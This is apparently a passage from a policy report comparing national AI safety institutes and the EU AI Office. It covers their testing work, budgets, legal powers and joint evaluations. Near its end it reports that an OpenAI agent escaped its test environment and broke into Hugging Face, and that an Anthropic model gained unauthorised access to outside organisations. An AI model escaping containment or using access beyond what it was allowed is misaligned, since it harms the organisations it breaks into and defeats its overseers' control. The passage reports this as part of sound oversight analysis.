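
### How much the tests change

AISI's critics doubt that its tests have much effect on whether and when a model is released. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that AISI isn't a regulator. They wrote that voluntary co-operation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. No public record appears to show a developer cancelling a release because of an AISI finding.

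Lack of time can also weaken the findings. In their joint reports in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, AISI and its American counterpart warned that they had worked for a limited period with finite resources. A short test that finds no flaws is less informative when a model is well protected, because its flaws take longer to find. If testers would need m hours on average to find a particular flaw, and their chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability that they miss it in T hours is e^(−T/m). With 40 hours of specialists' time, they would almost certainly find a flaw that takes 7 hours on average, but they would miss one that takes 70 hours about 56% of the time.

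The government replies that AISI improves models by working with developers. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release, and its findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. Computer Weekly quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the aim is to find and fix vulnerabilities "before they are widely used". This reply is fair for closed models, which developers can repair after release, but not for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

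AISI's defenders can also point to its influence inside government, which Transformer considers greater than CAISI's. The clearest example is a letter dated 29 November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", while stressing how uncertain they were. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read from the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and used it to launch a new set of principles for AI. There is no public record of CAISI reaching the president so directly.

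AISI has been less responsive to Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked in July to meet the institute. AISI did not offer a date until September, and MPs were away on the date it offered. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October. No statute sets out AISI's duties to Parliament, so it answers mainly to ministers.

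### Whether AISI should get legal powers

Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by early December 2026. In April 2026, Narayan restated in a written parliamentary answer the view that regulators should control the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, AISI's job is to gather evidence about the risks.

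Pressure for a law grew after the Hugging Face hack in July. In September, Onwurah asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. By October, Narayan (2026) was promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". In November, the business committee identified ten gaps in British rules. Those closest to AISI's work are the lack of powers to demand models, verify companies' safety claims, require incident reports and halt a release.

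Burnham's principles cover some of the same ground. He wants people to keep control of AI, developers to report incidents quickly, independent experts to check how companies manage risks, and AI to serve good ends. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the experts might work inside the companies. Burnham presented this as the start of a conversation before Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he didn't announce a bill. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about its safety work, a kind of dispute that the company gets to settle when verification is voluntary.

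A law needn't turn AISI into a regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that it shouldn't, because AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. The think tank favours a narrow law on frontier AI safety that leaves the technical details to competent authorities. One way to combine this with the committee's demands would be to let another body require access and stop a release, while AISI carried out the tests.

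Companies would know, however, that anything they showed AISI could end up with the regulator, and they might stop volunteering the internal details that now make its searches much faster. Guaranteed access seems worth that risk, particularly after September 2026, but Parliament could reduce the risk by requiring developers to hand over specific things, such as a version of the model without safeguards, a month before release.

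## Institutes in Asia and Canada, and the EU AI Office

The European Union already has much of the law that British MPs are asking for. Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information about AI models and access to them, and the Commission can fine developers that refuse. The institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada don't have these powers. They mostly write guidance, do research and run tests with other countries.

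| Body | Founded | Parent body | Legal basis | Latest budget | Staff | Example of evaluation work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a government IT agency | Government strategy | Missing | About 30, including part-time (March 2026) | Free software for testing AI systems |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a research institute | AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026 | Missing; "sharply increased" for 2026 | Missing | Safety evaluations of deepfakes, planned for 2025 |
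| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | S$50 million for the whole host centre (2022, old) | Missing | Led a joint test of models in ten languages |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | Government decision | C$50 million over five years (2024, old) | Missing | Took part in the same joint test |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | AI Act | Missing; €9.08 million tender for outside help | 145 (July 2026) | Hired specialists to test models for chemical and biological dangers |

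A missing figure doesn't mean the body keeps it secret. The two old budgets need careful reading. Singapore's figure predates the institute. Canada's comes from its 2024 federal budget and averages C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is less than CAISI's appropriation.

### Japan's office for twelve ministries

Japan set up a small office to coordinate the work of other organisations. Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes a council led by the Cabinet Office, with 12 ministries and agencies and five technical organisations taking part. The council reviews government policy on AI safety, a steering committee under the institute's director assesses projects, and a secretariat inside IPA does the daily work.

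This arrangement costs little and gives the institute contacts across government and industry. More than 30 organisations have joined its working group on practical testing, which covers healthcare, robots, data quality and certification. A ministry that regulates hospitals, for example, can get advice on AI without hiring its own specialists.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose members have different rules for handling information, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay add to its recruitment problems. Even its executive director, Akiko Murakami, has another job, as group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo.

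The institute's main evaluation product is a free testing tool with a dataset, released in September 2025. It turns the institute's written guides into tests that a company can run on its own AI system. About ten companies have since advised on improvements. The tool might be very useful to a firm that sells a customer service chatbot, but it doesn't show the government what the most advanced models can do.

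In March 2026 the institute was still planning to build an environment for independent evaluation, which it hopes will lead to tests of how people could misuse frontier models. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. The Japanese cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 called for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately. By July the secretariat had gone from six teams to three, one of them for evaluation and research, so the emphasis seems to be moving towards testing.

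### Research organisations in South Korea, Singapore and Canada

South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). ETRI's organisation chart lists the institute beside laboratories for AI computing and telecommunications, and the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. A new institute inside an established laboratory has a payroll, buildings and colleagues with relevant skills from the first day, but it also has to fit the host's pay scales and priorities.

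The Korean institute has the firmest legal basis of the four national ones. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the OECD lists an AI Safety Institute among the bodies the Act establishes. This makes it harder for a minister to abolish than Japan's or Canada's institute.

Much of what the institute tests still depends on funding. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that Kim planned safety evaluations of deepfakes partly because the government had already budgeted for countermeasures against them. The institute opened with a consortium of 24 companies and research bodies. Yoo's *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (2025) reports that, about a year later, Kim expected to spend the larger 2026 budget on testing capacity and partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American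 data and evaluation company.

In 2024, Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute. The centre already did research on privacy and trustworthy technology, so its S$50 million budget is a poor guide to its spending on AI tests.

Singapore also hosts an international red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make AI models misbehave. The Japanese institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 session so they could learn the techniques. Hosting the challenge is a sensible investment for a small country like Singapore, because a model can behave well in English but badly in Malay, and American developers have few staff who would notice.

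Canada's institute (also abbreviated CAISI, like the American centre) belongs to a ministry, but much of its research takes place at the National Research Council and through CIFAR, an organisation that funds academic researchers. Working through CIFAR gives Canada access to well-known academics without putting them on the government payroll. However, an academic funded for a two-year project can't necessarily drop it to test a model that comes out next week.

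### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is a regulator, so it can compel developers to comply with the AI Act. The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

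Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the powers in the order in which the office would normally use them:

1. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information, such as a developer's own test reports.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including source code.
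3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

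A case can end without a fine. The developer can offer commitments during talks with the office, and the Commission can make them legally binding. This could be quicker than years of litigation if the commitments are specific enough for someone to check.

The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. That exception matters less over time because developers often replace their leading models.

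In the spring of 2026, Members of the European Parliament were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic had voluntarily offered to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied to Parliament that from August "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A company can still avoid the law by keeping a model out of Europe, but it would give up a very large market.

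### Who does the testing

The EU AI Office is less of a testing body than its size suggests. In July, a Commission official put its headcount at 145 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Only 38 of them worked in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The other half worked in areas such as robotics, health and helping businesses adopt AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* still gives the older figure of "more than 125".

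Virkkunen told Parliament in a reply that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 21 technical specialists and probably not many more than 40, compared with more than 100 at Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* adds that the Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds, though some may not work on safety.

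Senior posts took even longer to fill. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from the office's launch until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, a digital policy official (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The office still had no lead scientific adviser then, but has since appointed one.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

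Outside evaluators fill part of the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of which each cover one kind of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; manipulation; and broader effects on society.

The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year plan in which the consortium will first set out how someone might use AI to make such a weapon, then build tests for the dangerous steps, and then try to get models to help with them. Its members include SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. The Commission would struggle to hire such specialists itself. But if all six lots run for three years, the tender provides only about €3 million a year in total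 for the dangers on the list.

The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The panel can formally warn the office about a systemic risk, which is one of the two grounds for evaluating a model.

Some people and organisations have more than one of these roles. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the panel. SaferAI, another member of the consortium, was among the organisations behind a public letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and the Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interest. But a developer facing a large fine would probably argue that the evaluators had already taken a side.

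### The first four months of enforcement

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

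These were "simple" requests. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers when those fall short (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

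Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. An institute that relies on agreements rather than legal powers could only have accepted the documents or asked again.

It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's powers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts who doubted how far the office's powers extend. On this view, the Act doesn't cover a model that breaks out of a laboratory, because the Act regulates products and the model isn't one yet.

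The Commission can point to its own guidance, which says that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use, and must notify the Commission even before the model reaches the market. It would be odd if developers had to assess the danger of an escape but the AI Office couldn't ask about an actual one. The argument is strongest for a model that is also on sale in Europe and weakest for one the developer never releases. The guidance isn't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

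By early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer under these rules, published an evaluation of a model or ordered a recall. Four months is too short to call that a failure. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases under its law on online platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Draft procedural rules would also give it plenty of time, since any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

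Politics may slow the EU AI Office down more than procedure does. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Most developers of the most capable models are American, so any serious AI case is likely to bring similar threats.

### Why the budgets are hard to compare

Suppose one institute receives $10 million a year. It gives $4 million to universities as grants and spends $1 million on computing, which leaves enough to employ 20 people at $250,000 each. A second institute receives only $5 million and spends it all on 20 people of its own. It also borrows ten people from agencies that keep paying their salaries, and runs its tests on a national supercomputer for free. The second institute therefore has 50% more people on half the budget.

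Real budgets differ in all these ways. Examples include AISI's grants and public computers, and CAISI's power to borrow staff. Canada's budget pays for outside research. The budget figure for Japan's institute isn't available, and it wouldn't include the AI safety research that its partner organisations do.

Headcounts have the same problem. The Japanese institute's report gives about 60 staff for CAISI, 200 for AISI and 60 for the EU AI Office. The AISI figure probably includes policy and support staff as well as researchers. The CAISI figure is close to the total for all of NIST's AI work, so it may include people outside the centre. The EU figure is less than half the Commission's own count and may cover only some of the teams.

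The most useful single figure would be the number of people who spend most of their time testing models, but none of these bodies seems to publish it in a comparable form.

### The international network and its joint tests

Small institutes can save money by sharing work, and since November 2024 they have had a network for doing so. The United States started it and Britain now coordinates it. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members agreed to change its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" as the American and British institutes had done.

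The members have run three joint exercises. For the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

For the second, which Singapore led, testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. How well the safeguards held depended on the language and the kind of harm. The marks AI models gave the answers sometimes differed from those of human reviewers, so an institute that relied on automatic marking alone could have misjudged how safe a model was.

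The third exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests, because methods for testing agents were still immature. The network published the results of the second and third exercises in mid-2025. In February 2026 it published a paper on what its members agree about, including that an evaluation needs a clear purpose. That is a modest result for 15 months of meetings, although members have to agree on methods before anyone can compare scores.

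Sharing reduces the cost of building tests. If ten institutes each contribute 100 tasks of the same kind, a score of 35% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, instead of 9 with one institute's tasks, and no member has to write all 1,000. Sharing helps even more with tests in different languages, since Kenya can check answers in Kiswahili far more cheaply than Britain can. But all ten institutes have to keep the questions secret, and one leak could spoil the test for everyone.

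The network can't share access so easily, because developers make separate agreements with particular governments. Every member can test an open-weight model, but normally only after its release. It also needs people who can run the tests and understand the results. CAISI and AISI could assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 together because both had hacking specialists. An institute of 30 people, most of whom write guides and coordinate ministries, could have contributed much less.

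Shared work therefore makes up for a small budget mainly in tests of released models, especially tests of languages and cultures that the large institutes would otherwise neglect. Kim said in October 2025 that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy. If the US government restricted what its partners could see, as it reportedly did to Britain in the autumn of 2026, the smaller members could not independently test a closed American model before its release. The EU, however, has the legal power to demand access once such a model is on its market.
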